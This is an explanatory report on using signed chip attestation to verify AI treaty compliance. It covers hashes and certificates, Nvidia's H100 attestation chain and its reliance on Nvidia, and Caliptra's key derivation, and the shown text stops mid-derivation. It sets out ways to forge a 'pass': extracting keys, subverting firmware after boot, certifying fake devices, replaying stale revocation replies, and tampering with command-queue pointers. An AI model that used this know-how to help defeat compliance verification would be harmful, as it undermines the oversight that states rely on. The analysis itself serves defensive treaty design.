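# Remote attestation for AI treaties: when a rival state can trust a compliance verdict signed by a chip

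## What a signed compliance verdict proves and which links stand behind it

Remote attestation is a procedure by which a device sends signed evidence of its identity and software to someone who is not present. A bank can use it to reject machines that run unapproved software, and a company that rents computers in a data centre can use it to check what software started on them before uploading confidential data. People who study AI arms control are considering a harder use, in which states would check each other's compliance with any agreed limits on training or running large AI models. Some of the evidence could come from AI accelerators, the specialised processors that do this work.

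*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists security features inside the chip as one of six largely independent layers of verification, alongside others such as external monitoring devices and human sources such as whistleblowers. In that paper's account, the chip might log traces of its activity for later confidential analysis. A signed compliance verdict goes further, because the chip itself compares its work with the treaty rule and signs a result of "pass" or "fail". The inspected state owns and holds the chip. The verifying state, or an inspectorate acting for it, receives the verdict remotely and must decide whether to believe it. That decision depends on a chain of keys, firmware and institutions, most of which the verifying state neither built nor controls.

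### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The commonly used SHA-256 gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, even the smallest edit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Two states can therefore agree on an exact version of a firmware image or a treaty rule by comparing 64 characters. A measurement is a hash of a piece of firmware that a chip computes and records before the firmware takes effect.

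A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer uses a secret private key to produce a signature from a message, and anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature against the message. If one bit of the message changes, the check fails. A valid signature shows that a holder of the private key signed that exact message, but not that the message is true.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. The body that signs it, called a certificate authority, has its own key, which a higher authority may certify in turn, and so on up to a root key that the recipient has to accept without further proof. The accelerator typically holds two keys at the bottom of this chain. The device identity key is unique to the chip and is based on a secret fixed at manufacture. It is used to certify the attestation key, which signs the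 everyday reports. Nvidia's H100 accelerator already has a working chain like this, with Nvidia at the top.

### Who vouches for what

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the usual source of vocabulary for remote attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it in January 2023 as an informational document, not an internet standard. It defines roles but not protocols. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. In a treaty, this is the accelerator with its secure element, a small isolated processor that holds keys and signs reports. A verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party acts on the outcome. An endorser vouches that the device can measure and sign reliably. A reference-value provider supplies the measurements that approved firmware should produce.

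One body can hold several roles, and who holds which role matters more in a treaty than in an office network. The verifying state can be both verifier and relying party, and it would be unwise to give up the verifier role. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the device sends its evidence to a verifier, gets back a signed result and shows that result to anyone who asks, as a traveller shows a passport. This is convenient because the relying party needs a trust relationship with only one organisation. But a state that relied on a foreign verifier in this way would be accepting one signature in place of every check described below. The endorser and the reference-value provider are both typically the manufacturer, and a verifying state that did not make the chip cannot simply take over those roles.

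Evidence inside the chip builds up in layers. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a machine whose permanent, read-only code measures the bootloader before starting it. The bootloader then measures the operating system kernel before starting that. Engineers call this sequence measured boot. Nothing measures the read-only code, which is part of the root of trust, the hardware and permanent code that everyone must assume behaves correctly. The only evidence that it does is the endorser's assurance.

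### The signed message

A minimal treaty verdict could take this form:

Sign(attestation key; verdict, hash of the treaty rule, measurements, nonce, counter)

One signature covers everything after the semicolon, so replacing any single field invalidates the signature. The signed message and the certificates for the attestation key are sent together as the attestation report.

In an invented case, a treaty bars any accelerator from performing more than 10²¹ training operations in thirty days outside a registered job. At noon on 3 March, the verifying state sends a nonce, a fresh random number, to accelerator 4471 in one of the inspected state's declared data centres. Four seconds later, the verifying state receives a report with these contents.

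| Field | Value in the example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | pass | With the signature over it, anyone changing "fail" to "pass" on the way |
| Hash of the treaty rule | 9c1e… | Testing the chip against an old or laxer rule and presenting the result as a pass on the current one |
| Measurements | a41b… (boot firmware), 5d07… (accelerator firmware) | Loading altered firmware that signs "pass" whatever the chip does |
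| Nonce | e830… | Replaying a report that the chip signed before the violation began |
| Counter | 212 | Running the self-check repeatedly and sending only the passes, since a missing number betrays a missing report |

### One report, checked from start to finish

A valid signature proves that someone or something holding the attestation key signed the message, and that nobody has altered it since. The verifying state still has to assume that only the chip holds the key, because a rival state that has extracted it can sign "pass" on a laptop. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many cases the device's owner must be unable to extract its keys. They say a highly protected device has to withstand attackers who open the chip's package, disturb its power supply or clock, inject faults, or read secrets from its radio emissions and power draw.

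The verifying state next checks the certificates. The device identity key certifies the attestation key, the chipmaker's certificate authority certifies the device identity key, and the chipmaker's root key certifies the authority. If every signature is valid, someone with the chipmaker's authority certified a chip numbered 4471. The verifying state still has to find 4471 in the declared inventory, because any genuine chip from the same maker would pass these checks. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point about an employer that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network, not every healthy laptop of that brand.

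This second check rests mostly on assumptions about the factory. If the manufacturer generates keys outside the chip and copies them in, a spy at the factory can copy them too. If the chip generates its own key, a spy can substitute a different public key when the chip's is sent for certification. The verifying state assumes that neither happened, that the root private key has never leaked, and that its own copy of the root public key is correct.

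A genuine certificate may no longer be trustworthy. An authority revokes a certificate or key by declaring that others must no longer accept it, and the verifying state checks every certificate in the chain against the authority's current revocation list. Finding none there proves that the authority had not revoked any of them when it issued the list. The list would not include a key that a thief had copied unnoticed, or one whose theft the authority had reasons to keep quiet.

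The two measurements match the reference values for approved firmware. If the root of trust worked correctly, the chip loaded the approved firmware at start-up. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) treats a successful attestation as evidence about the software state at launch, with its strength depending on the hardware, the freshness of the list of approved values and the trust placed in the vendor. The boot measurement does not change if an attacker takes over the firmware an hour after start-up. The verifying state also assumes that the approved firmware has no exploitable fault and that the reference values are authentic, since anyone able to alter them can make bad firmware match. A mismatch is weaker evidence of cheating than it looks, because the operator may have installed a routine update that has not yet been added to the list.

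The verifying state checks freshness last. The report contains the nonce that the state sent, and the counter has moved from 211 to 212. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes the attack that a nonce prevents, in which the attacker saves a report from before the system was corrupted and resends it afterwards. Because this report contains the right nonce, it must have been produced after noon, but the verdict in it could be older. If the chip had computed "pass" at six in the morning, stored it, and signed it when the challenge came, the nonce would still be correct even though the verdict was six hours old.

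Birkholz and colleagues deal with this by adding two intervals and comparing the sum with a limit:

(time of appraisal − time the nonce went out) + (time of signing − time the value arose) < threshold

The verifying state can measure the first interval, here a few seconds, on its own clock, but only the chip can report the second. With a threshold of one hour, the six-hour-old verdict fails if the chip reports the interval honestly, which depends on the firmware. A designer could avoid the extra field by having the firmware compute a new verdict after each nonce, but the verifying state would then rely on the measurement of that firmware instead. The counter helps only if the owner cannot reset it. Sites without a live connection need other ways to date a report, and nuclear inspectors have had to develop such methods.

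The verifying state ends up with a conditional statement. If the key never left the chip, the chipmaker certified honestly, and the firmware does what its reviewers believe, then accelerator 4471 applied the agreed rule and the result was "pass".

The closest published trial of such a message is a small one in Sokolov (2026), *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*. Sokolov took a record of an AI agent's action, hashed its outcome together with a fresh nonce, and put the result inside a signed report from a trusted platform module, a security chip common in ordinary computers. A good report with a fresh nonce passed. When Sokolov changed the measurement standing in for the AI model, the signature stayed valid but the measurement no longer matched the reference value. A replayed report failed the nonce check, and a forged outcome attached to a genuine report also failed. The security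 chip was emulated in software, and the checking program did not examine endorsement chains. The trial therefore supports the logic of the signature, measurement and nonce checks, but gives no evidence about certificates, revocation or a key's resistance to physical attack. In Sokolov's view, hardware attestation still requires trust, but moves it to the vendor's endorsements and the verifier's independence.

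### When the chip's owner is the suspect

Commercial attestation also assumes that a machine's owner may be dishonest, but it limits what that owner is assumed able to do. In the cloud, customers typically rely on a trusted execution environment, a region of the processor that the hardware isolates even from the machine's operating system. *TrustMee* (2026), a design for checking reports from such environments, makes the fairly typical assumption that the cloud provider may control the host's operating system, the software that manages its virtual machines, and the network, but cannot make the attestation mechanism sign false measurements. Trusting the provider that far is often sensible for a company renting servers, because a provider caught physically tampering with its own processors would lose its customers.

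A treaty has to address what that list leaves out. The inspected state is the party under suspicion, and it keeps the chips in its own buildings for years, where it can have a national laboratory work on them. It may also control the company that made them. Birkholz and colleagues recognise that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible. They describe a common response in which an owner trusts the devices on its own premises and may run its own endorser to vouch for those devices alone. Under a treaty, that would mean the suspected state was certifying its own chips.

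A failed check also has more serious consequences between states. A bank that receives a bad report refuses the connection, and the customer tries again. A verifying state that receives a bad report, or none, has to decide whether the hardware failed or the other state violated the treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does, or make the refusal itself a procedural violation. Either rule would make the consequences of an innocent hardware fault more serious, and such faults would be routine with thousands of chips.

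*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that using trusted execution environments to attest to the workload on AI accelerators still requires research and development before it is fit for governance. It names Nvidia's H100 as the most relevant starting point because the protected environment is on the accelerator itself.

### Three attackers

To get a false "pass", the inspected state can try to extract an attestation key, subvert the firmware after start-up, or reset the counter and discard the failures. It has the chips in its possession and can practise on as many spares as it likes. Better shielding and tamper evidence (seals or enclosures on which interference leaves a trace that an inspector can find) make these attacks slower and riskier.

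The chipmaker's home state can undermine attestation without touching the chip. It can order or persuade the company to certify a key that isn't in any real accelerator, approve firmware with a hidden flaw, or revoke valid certificates. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, notes that nothing in the design of remote attestation prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly producing valid attestations, and that the resulting fake device could join a network undetected. The checks in the worked example would not catch such a device, because its certificates would be genuine.

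The chip's origin determines whose interest that power serves. For a Chinese accelerator in China or an American one in the United States, the chip's home state is the inspected state, and the danger is a false "pass". For an American accelerator in China, the home state may well be the verifying state. Both arrangements are possible. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese orders were few while the country tried to build its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

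The verifying state can cheat as well, either to spy or to fake a violation. Attestation reports reveal what a device is and which firmware it runs, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that knowing a device runs a weak version helps an attacker target it. They describe two defences. The device can demand an attestation from the verifier before answering, or it can prove that it belongs to a large group without revealing which member it is. A treaty that has to count individual chips could make little use of the second defence.

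Faking a violation is harder, since a verifying state without the attestation key cannot forge a "fail". But it can claim that a report never arrived, or quietly change its reference values so that compliant firmware no longer matches. The inspected state's best protection is to keep a copy of every report and insist that both sides sign the reference values and the rule in advance, so that a third party can repeat the checks. This doesn't work if the verifying state also controls the chipmaker, which could certify a second "accelerator 4471" that signs whatever its makers want.

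### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature does not show that the rule was well written, even when there is no attacker. The invented treaty above is badly written, because 100,000 accelerators could each perform 9 × 10²⁰ unregistered training operations in thirty days, for a total of 9 × 10²⁵, with every chip under its limit and every "pass" true. For Baker and colleagues, judging whether a technical rule serves its political purpose is a separate analysis, which verification cannot replace.

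A signature also doesn't show that the chip classified its workload correctly, because a chip that misclassifies a training run will still produce a valid signature. Training a model and running a finished one use much of the same arithmetic, and the operator controls the code, so they could try to disguise one as the other. Baker and colleagues list verifying workload code despite deliberate obfuscation as an open research challenge for on-chip verification.

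A signature also does not rule out undeclared chips, however strong the attestation behind it. The verifying state can send nonces only to accelerators it knows about, so a hidden data centre produces no failed reports. Baker and colleagues treat finding undeclared computing as a separate verification goal from checking declared work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to track chips under an international agreement, adds that the parties must specify which chip types to track and must verify all computing power above the treaty's threshold.

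### The diplomatic position in late 2026

No agreement between states uses chip verdicts, and talks between the United States and China have not come close to one. AI safety was on the agenda when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, but they signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Their September summit in Washington produced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), but no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans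 in charge of military AI*).

Verification has so far been a matter for researchers. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that works on international cooperation over AI risks, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. In it, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They find that some mechanisms are more mature than others and that workable arrangements need more research, testing and contact with both governments. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

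## Nvidia's H100: a working chain with the chipmaker as sole authority

Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) used to accelerate AI, can already sign a report about its own firmware. This feature is part of confidential computing, which lets a customer process private data or run a private model on a rented machine without the machine's owner being able to read either.

Nvidia has published overviews of the design but few specifications, and most of the firmware is closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the design from the outside in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, published the work at the MLSys conference in 2026. They used a server with two AMD processors and eight H100s, though its software only let them attach one GPU to a protected virtual machine. They added logging code to the Nvidia drivers whose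 source is public, and placed modified libraries beneath the closed software to record its calls. They also intercepted attestation reports and certificates sent by the GPU, and compared what they saw with Nvidia's patents. These methods give good evidence about anything that passes between the host computer and the GPU, but the team mostly had to infer what happens inside the GPU.

### From the fused secret to the attestation key

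During manufacturing, Nvidia burns the device identity key into fuses on the chip, which nobody can rewrite afterwards. A verifying state would want to know whether anything outside the chip ever held a copy. Nvidia says in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026), a blog post about its newer Blackwell chips, that it never exposes the private key to software, firmware or the host system. But its terms for confidential computing, last modified in September 2026, list the "device unique identity key pair" among the data the company may collect, and a key pair includes the private key. The most likely explanation is loose drafting, though a rival state would want Nvidia to clarify this.

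When the GPU powers up, several small processors inside it start in a fixed order. Gu and colleagues took this order from an Nvidia engineer's post on the company's developer forum. On boards that have a separate controller made by Microchip, that controller starts first. The controller and the permanent code of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) both check the FSP's firmware before it runs. The GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU, starts next, and SEC2, the security processor that appears to have sole access to the device identity key, starts last.

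The host supplies the GSP's firmware at each start-up. A hostile host can withhold or corrupt that firmware, but it can't substitute its own, because the GPU accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The driver copies two firmware images into unprotected memory, then sends the FSP the first image's address, hash, public key and signature. The FSP copies that image into the GPU, verifies the signature and allows the image to run. The first image then loads and verifies the second.

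A signature check alone doesn't tell a remote party which signed version is running, and an old one may have a known flaw. The GPU therefore measures its firmware as well, and combines those measurements with the fused secret to derive the attestation key:

attestation key = f(fused secret, firmware measurements)

Here f stands for the mixing step. If the measured firmware changes, so does the attestation key, and the device identity key has to certify the new one. The certificate includes a firmware identifier, which Nvidia's verification software compares with the report. If an attacker uses a firmware flaw to steal an attestation key but not the fused secret, the stolen key's certificate still identifies the flawed firmware, so the verifying state can refuse the certificate. But an attacker who extracts the fused secret could derive the attestation key for any firmware whose measurements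 they know.

Nvidia doesn't promise to stop that kind of extraction. Its white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) puts "sophisticated physical attacks" outside the design's scope. Gu and colleagues write that opening the package to probe the circuits is difficult and quite likely to destroy the chip, but an inspected state with thousands of H100s could sacrifice a few.

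### Five certificates and 64 records

The software that checks the GPU normally runs inside the protected virtual machine on the host. It begins by collecting five certificates.

| Certificate | Key that signs it | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU's device identity key | GPU |
| Device identity | Nvidia's provisioning authority | GPU |
| Provisioner | Nvidia's authority for that GPU model | Driver |
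| Model | Nvidia's root key | Driver |
| Root | Nvidia's root key (self-signed) | Driver, then replaced with a local copy |

The replacement in the last row matters because an attacker who controlled the driver could supply a false root certificate with four false certificates under it, and all the signatures would match. A root certificate stored in advance prevents this attack. The software then verifies the signatures and checks with Nvidia's online revocation service whether any of the certificates have been revoked.

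The provisioning authority deserves as much attention as the root. Nvidia describes a similar hierarchy for security chips in the switch trays of its server racks, with an intermediate authority at headquarters and a separate provisioning authority for each factory. If the company organises GPU certificates the same way, someone who took over one factory's signing system could certify fake devices without access to the root key.

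Once it has accepted the certificates, the software sends a nonce and receives the attestation report. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a format field, a size and the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block gives the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the GPU board. Nvidia publishes the reference values in signed files called reference integrity manifests, one for each driver version and one for each VBIOS version. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service, the company generates these files as part of its driver and VBIOS builds and hosts them in a central repository. The checking software reads the two version numbers, downloads the matching files and verifies their signatures through another chain of Nvidia certificates. It then compares the measurements with the reference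 values and fails the GPU if there is a single mismatch. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU into its ready state and start running programs.

### Where the check depends on Nvidia

Nvidia controls four steps in this procedure. Each gives the company, or a government able to compel it, a way to make the verifying state accept something false.

| What Nvidia does | What it could make the verifying state accept |
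|---|---|
| Certifies device identity keys | A program on an ordinary server that poses as an H100 and sends whatever measurements the state expects |
| Signs firmware | A real H100 running firmware with a hidden function |
| Publishes reference values | The measurements of that altered firmware as the approved ones |
| Answers revocation queries | A stolen key as "good", or a compliant GPU's key as "revoked" |

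Nvidia also offers to do the whole comparison itself, through the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service. Under its terms, the service receives evidence from a device, compares it with Nvidia's reference values and returns "a signed pass or fail report". The report resembles a treaty verdict in form, but it covers the state of the GPU, not the work it did. A verifying state that relied on the service would be using the passport model, with Nvidia judging the evidence and issuing the result.

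Running the checking software locally removes only that last dependence. Intel offers customers a local checker for Nvidia GPUs, but according to its documentation, the checker still needs Nvidia's reference files and revocation answers. For offline sites, Nvidia sells software called Trust Outpost that stores copies of both. According to Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, access requires an agreement with the company, so even an inspectorate working offline would first have to become a customer.

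Stored replies from the revocation service can also be out of date. The service replies "good", "revoked" or "unknown", and Nvidia certifies the key that signs the reply. The sample reply in Nvidia's *API Documentation* was valid for one day, and the nonce in a request is optional. If the checking software omitted the nonce, someone controlling the network could save a "good" reply and keep presenting it after Nvidia revoked the certificate, until the reply expired.

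A careful verifying state could catch some abuses. If it archived every reference file and refused new firmware until its own experts had examined it, Nvidia could not change the firmware secretly. But the experts would be studying a closed binary and might well miss a hidden function. A false device certificate would be much harder to notice, since Nvidia could issue one without changing any public file. The state's main defence would be to count the physical chips and match each one to its certificate.

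Nvidia is a Californian company, so the United States is the government best placed to compel it. If the chips under inspection were in China, Washington could disrupt the inspections by having Nvidia revoke a driver or VBIOS version. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that a revoked version is no longer usable and that users must change to another. A single revocation could therefore make every GPU running that version fail, even if nobody in China had done anything different. Chinese authorities have already questioned Nvidia about alleged back doors in its H20 and would be unlikely to overlook this risk.

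Using the online services would also reveal information to Nvidia, whose terms allow it to collect users' IP addresses and the certificates that identify individual GPUs. Routine treaty checks could give the company a running record of which GPUs an inspectorate was examining and when.

Owners can't easily substitute another authority. Some Nvidia hardware uses separate security controllers, and in March 2026 documentation for them, Nvidia writes that all their certificates lead to an Nvidia root and that other attestation certificates "are not supported". But Nvidia's ConnectX-9 network card has spare slots for customers' own certificate chains, so the company can build hardware with room for a second authority.

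### Why the host processor needs its own attestation

The H100's confidential mode needs a host processor that can isolate a virtual machine from the rest of the computer and encrypt its memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX both provide this. The Nvidia driver runs inside that virtual machine, where it negotiates the keys that protect traffic to and from the GPU.

In a thread on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that their GPU still passed attestation after they compiled and loaded a modified driver for another project. The reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. Nvidia's attestation doesn't directly check the driver itself. An altered driver could therefore leak the encryption keys while the GPU's report on its own firmware remained accurate. Only the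 host processor's attestation, if it extends to the driver, would expose the change.

The same gap affects any treaty rule about workloads. The GPU's report has no hash of the training program or the model, because those arrive from the virtual machine after start-up. To find out which program was using the GPU, a verifying state would need the host processor's signed measurements of the virtual machine.

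The two reports must also come from the same machine. Otherwise the owner of a tampered machine could answer the GPU challenge with a report from an untampered GPU elsewhere. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial network that rents machines from anonymous owners and so has to treat them as untrustworthy. The network's software embeds the GPU's attestation result in the message that the Intel processor signs, so that one signature covers both. It repeats the procedure with a new nonce about every 72 minutes. This setting is closer to a treaty than ordinary cloud attestation is, although the machines' owners, unlike a rival state, presumably don't have the support of national laboratories.

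Involving the host adds a second manufacturer's root key, firmware and revocation decisions to the chain. AMD and Intel are both American, so adding either company does not bring in a second government. The host also adds its own weaknesses. Gu and colleagues warn that any compromise of the protected virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection, and they cite many published flaws in both companies' designs, some of which require physical access to exploit.

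### What the closed firmware conceals

Gu and colleagues could not determine which internal processor performs attestation. Nvidia staff said in a conference talk that the FSP does, while the company's patents describe SEC2 doing it. The team considers the difference unimportant for security because users have to trust both processors anyway. That is reasonable for a customer who already trusts Nvidia, but a state trying to review every piece of code that can use the identity key would need to know which processor runs that code. The team also could not observe the hand-over from the GSP to SEC2 during start-up, because it takes place inside the chip.

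Some controls remain visible to the host for reasons Nvidia hasn't explained. The researchers wrote a program that read a 16-megabyte control region of the GPU four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads in all. With confidential mode off, 7.94 percent of the reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, only 1,042 locations still returned one. The researchers ask Nvidia to explain what these locations do and why they have to stay accessible. The experiment doesn't show whether leaving them accessible is safe.

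The team found weaknesses in how traffic is protected after start-up and reported them to Nvidia. The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GSP but leaves the queue's bookkeeping unencrypted in memory, including the pointers that mark the next command to read or write. An attacker who controls the host could change these pointers to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. This might matter a good deal to a treaty meter whose count depended on receiving every command. The researchers couldn't determine how well the system protects data sent through CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI programs use to run work on the GPU, because the relevant parts are closed. This data includes the model weights, the training data and the instructions the GPU executes.

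### Blackwell and Rubin

Large training runs use many GPUs, and the H100 generation protects groups of them only partially. In Protected PCIe mode, all eight GPUs in a server and their four connecting switches join one protected virtual machine, and attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that this mode encrypts traffic between the host and the GPUs, but not traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Someone with access to that connection could read or alter the data.

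On Blackwell, the next generation, Nvidia also encrypts NVLink, for up to eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with confidential mode on and off on a server with eight B200s. In well-configured systems, confidential mode reduced speed by about 1 to 3 percent when running finished models, and by 10 to 13 percent when training on all eight GPUs. A treaty that required confidential mode for training might therefore slow each party's training by about a tenth. The paper assumes the security guarantee holds and tests only the effect on speed.

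Nvidia advertises that its newest platform extends confidential computing to a whole rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, with 72 GPUs and 36 host processors. The host processors are Nvidia's own Vera chips, so their attestation would presumably also lead back to Nvidia instead of AMD or Intel. The protocols still lag behind the hardware. In the abstract of a June 2026 talk, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) say the challenges include attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single system, and binding separate components together so that nobody can relay a report from one machine or substitute another's parts.

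### From a healthy GPU to a treaty verdict

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything a current attestation result can contain. The latest version has 31 entries for each GPU. They cover certificate validity, firmware versions, the nonce, whether the measurements match, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. The overall result is either true or false. None of the entries records how many operations the GPU performed, what program it ran or whether it stayed under a limit. The measurements and nonce in the invented treaty report for accelerator 4471 have counterparts in this list, but the verdict, treaty-rule hash and report counter do not.

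Nvidia's blog post describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, before the customer releases any secrets. A limit on training over thirty days would also need a record that built up during the work and survived restarts. Repeating the present check every 72 minutes would show that the GPU was still in its approved state each time, but not what it had computed in between.

Confidential mode also hides the kind of information a treaty would need. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia disables the GPU's performance counters in this mode because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer is doing. Treaty firmware might read similar counters inside the GPU and release only "pass" or "fail", which would preserve most of the customer's privacy. But two governments that agreed on such firmware could not install it themselves, because the H100 runs only firmware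 signed by Nvidia. The company would have to write the treaty code or sign someone else's.

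## Caliptra: how an open design creates device keys and measures firmware

Most of the firmware that handles an H100's keys is closed, so a rival state's engineers have little to examine. Caliptra is a root of trust that chipmakers can build into their own processors, and anyone can read its circuit descriptions and firmware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project. It joined an open-hardware group within the Linux Foundation in December 2022 (CHIPS Alliance, 2022).

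Caliptra takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre on a modern chip. According to the main specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2024), revised for version 2.0 in July 2025, it starts and produces a chain of certificates in under 200 milliseconds. After that, it mostly waits for requests to store a measurement or sign something.

The licence lets any chipmaker use the design, in principle including a Chinese one, but fewer companies control changes to it. According to CHIPS Alliance's project slides, *Caliptra* (2025), a committee of the four founding companies decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote and licenses the Caliptra trademark. All four are American. A chipmaker elsewhere could maintain its own version of the code, but it could not use the trademark, which requires unmodified core hardware, or rely on the outside audits of the original.

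Caliptra's latest announced hardware release is version 2.1, from October 2025 (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). Engineers were scheduled to present parts of version 2.2 at an industry summit in October 2026 (CHIPS Alliance, 2026). It is harder to establish which chips on sale contain Caliptra. The specification lists Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips as committed to it, but names no models and does not list Nvidia's accelerators. After the project's launch, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* forecast that Microsoft and Google would require it in all the processors, networking chips and storage controllers they buy for their data centres. A treaty would instead need a declaration for each chip model.

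### Making the secret

Everything a Caliptra chip can prove about itself depends on one random number, the unique device secret. In version 1, the factory has to supply this secret. Typically, a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant computer that handles keys) generates 512 random bits, and factory equipment burns them into the chip's fuses.

Version 2 adds another method for chips that use the larger Caliptra subsystem. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the documentation for the version 2.1 boot code, describes the steps. The factory's test equipment sets a request bit through the chip's debug port. Caliptra's permanent code confirms that the chip is still in its manufacturing state, reads 512 bits from an on-chip random-number generator and writes them to the fuse controller, 32 or 64 bits at a time. The test equipment receives only a success or failure result.

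With either method, the fuses hold the number in scrambled form. At each full start-up, the hardware unscrambles it with a key built into the circuits of every chip of that type, uses the result and then erases it. Someone who copied the fuse values at the factory would also need this common key. CHIPS Alliance advises chipmakers to treat any such key as having little value, because an attacker can get it by taking one chip apart, without anyone noticing that the chip is missing.

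### From the secret to a certificate

The permanent code then derives the device identity key pair from the secret. It puts the public key in a certificate signing request and signs the request with the private key. Factory equipment reads the request through the debug port and passes it to the chipmaker's provisioning authority, which issues the certificate. People with access to the factory or the design could interfere at each step.

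| Step | If the factory supplies the secret | If the chip generates the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Create the secret | The generator's operator can copy it, choose it or give it to two chips | The designer of the random-number source can make it predictable |
| Burn it into the fuses | The programming equipment can copy it | The equipment never receives it, though a rigged fuse controller could leak it |
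| Derive the identity key | Anyone with the copied secret and the common unscrambling key can derive the same key | Only someone who has predicted or extracted the secret can do so |
| Collect the public key | Someone on the production line can send a different key | Same risk |
| Certify the public key | The chipmaker can certify a key that belongs to no chip | Same risk |

Generating the secret on the chip is better because it removes the factory's easiest chance to keep a copy. But outsiders will struggle to check the random-number source, because the chipmaker supplies the physical noise source and the specification does not cover analogue circuits. Caliptra's boot code tests the output for faults. By default, for example, it rejects a source that repeats the same bit 41 times in a row. Such tests would catch a broken generator, but a generator that secretly encrypted a counter with an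 intelligence agency's key would pass, because its output would look random to anyone without the key.

Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a guide to key derivation, includes a method that combines two sources:

device secret = KDF(randomness from the chip, randomness from outside)

KDF stands for key derivation function, which turns a secret and some other input into a new secret. The same inputs always give the same output, but nobody can work backwards from the output to the original secret. Google requires at least 256 bits from each source, so an attacker who knows only one of them can't compute the result. Under a treaty, the verifying state's representative could supply the outside randomness at the factory. A rigged generator would then not be enough to reveal the secret, provided the chip used the representative's number. Google also allows factories to inject ready-made secrets if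 they destroy their own copies, but a foreign state has no good way to confirm that they did.

Neither method prevents someone from substituting a different public key, because an ordinary server could generate its own key pair and sign a request with it. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that with version 1 alone, an attacker between the chip and the authority could submit their own request. Version 2 adds to the request an authentication code computed with a secret the vendor put in the chip. An outsider on the production line would need that secret to forge a request, but the vendor already has it.

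*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) takes this threat further. It describes a prototype AI accelerator, built by a team from Microsoft and the British chip company Graphcore, that is designed on the assumption that attackers control the factory. A separate security chip on the board generates its secret the first time it starts and never reveals it, even to Graphcore. To detect a substituted security chip, Graphcore would put a secret in the boot code for each batch. Before certifying a board, it would send a nonce and check that the reply was signed with a key derived from the batch secret. This protects the chipmaker well against a dishonest factory, but a verifying state would still have to trust Graphcore, which knows the batch secret and runs the certificate authority.

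Caliptra's device identity certificate is meant to last as long as the chip, and its expiry date is 31 December 9999. Within the chip's lifetime, someone might build a quantum computer large enough to calculate today's private signing keys from the public ones. Since version 2.0, Caliptra's certificates have therefore carried two signatures, one from a conventional elliptic-curve scheme and one from ML-DSA, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Version 2.1 adds protection against attackers who try to infer ML-DSA keys from side channels such as power consumption.

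### How one changed byte alters the keys

Caliptra derives its later keys according to DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, a standard from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group. Each layer of code follows the same rule before it starts the next one:

next secret = KDF(current secret, hash of next code)

The layer uses the new secret to derive a key pair for the next layer and signs a certificate containing that layer's public key and hash. It then erases or locks away its own secret and passes control to the next layer.

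Suppose accelerator 4471, from the invented treaty, starts in three layers. These are its permanent code, boot firmware with the approved hash a41b… and accelerator firmware with the approved hash 5d07…. The permanent code starts with a secret S₀, derived from the fuses:

S₁ = KDF(S₀, a41b…)

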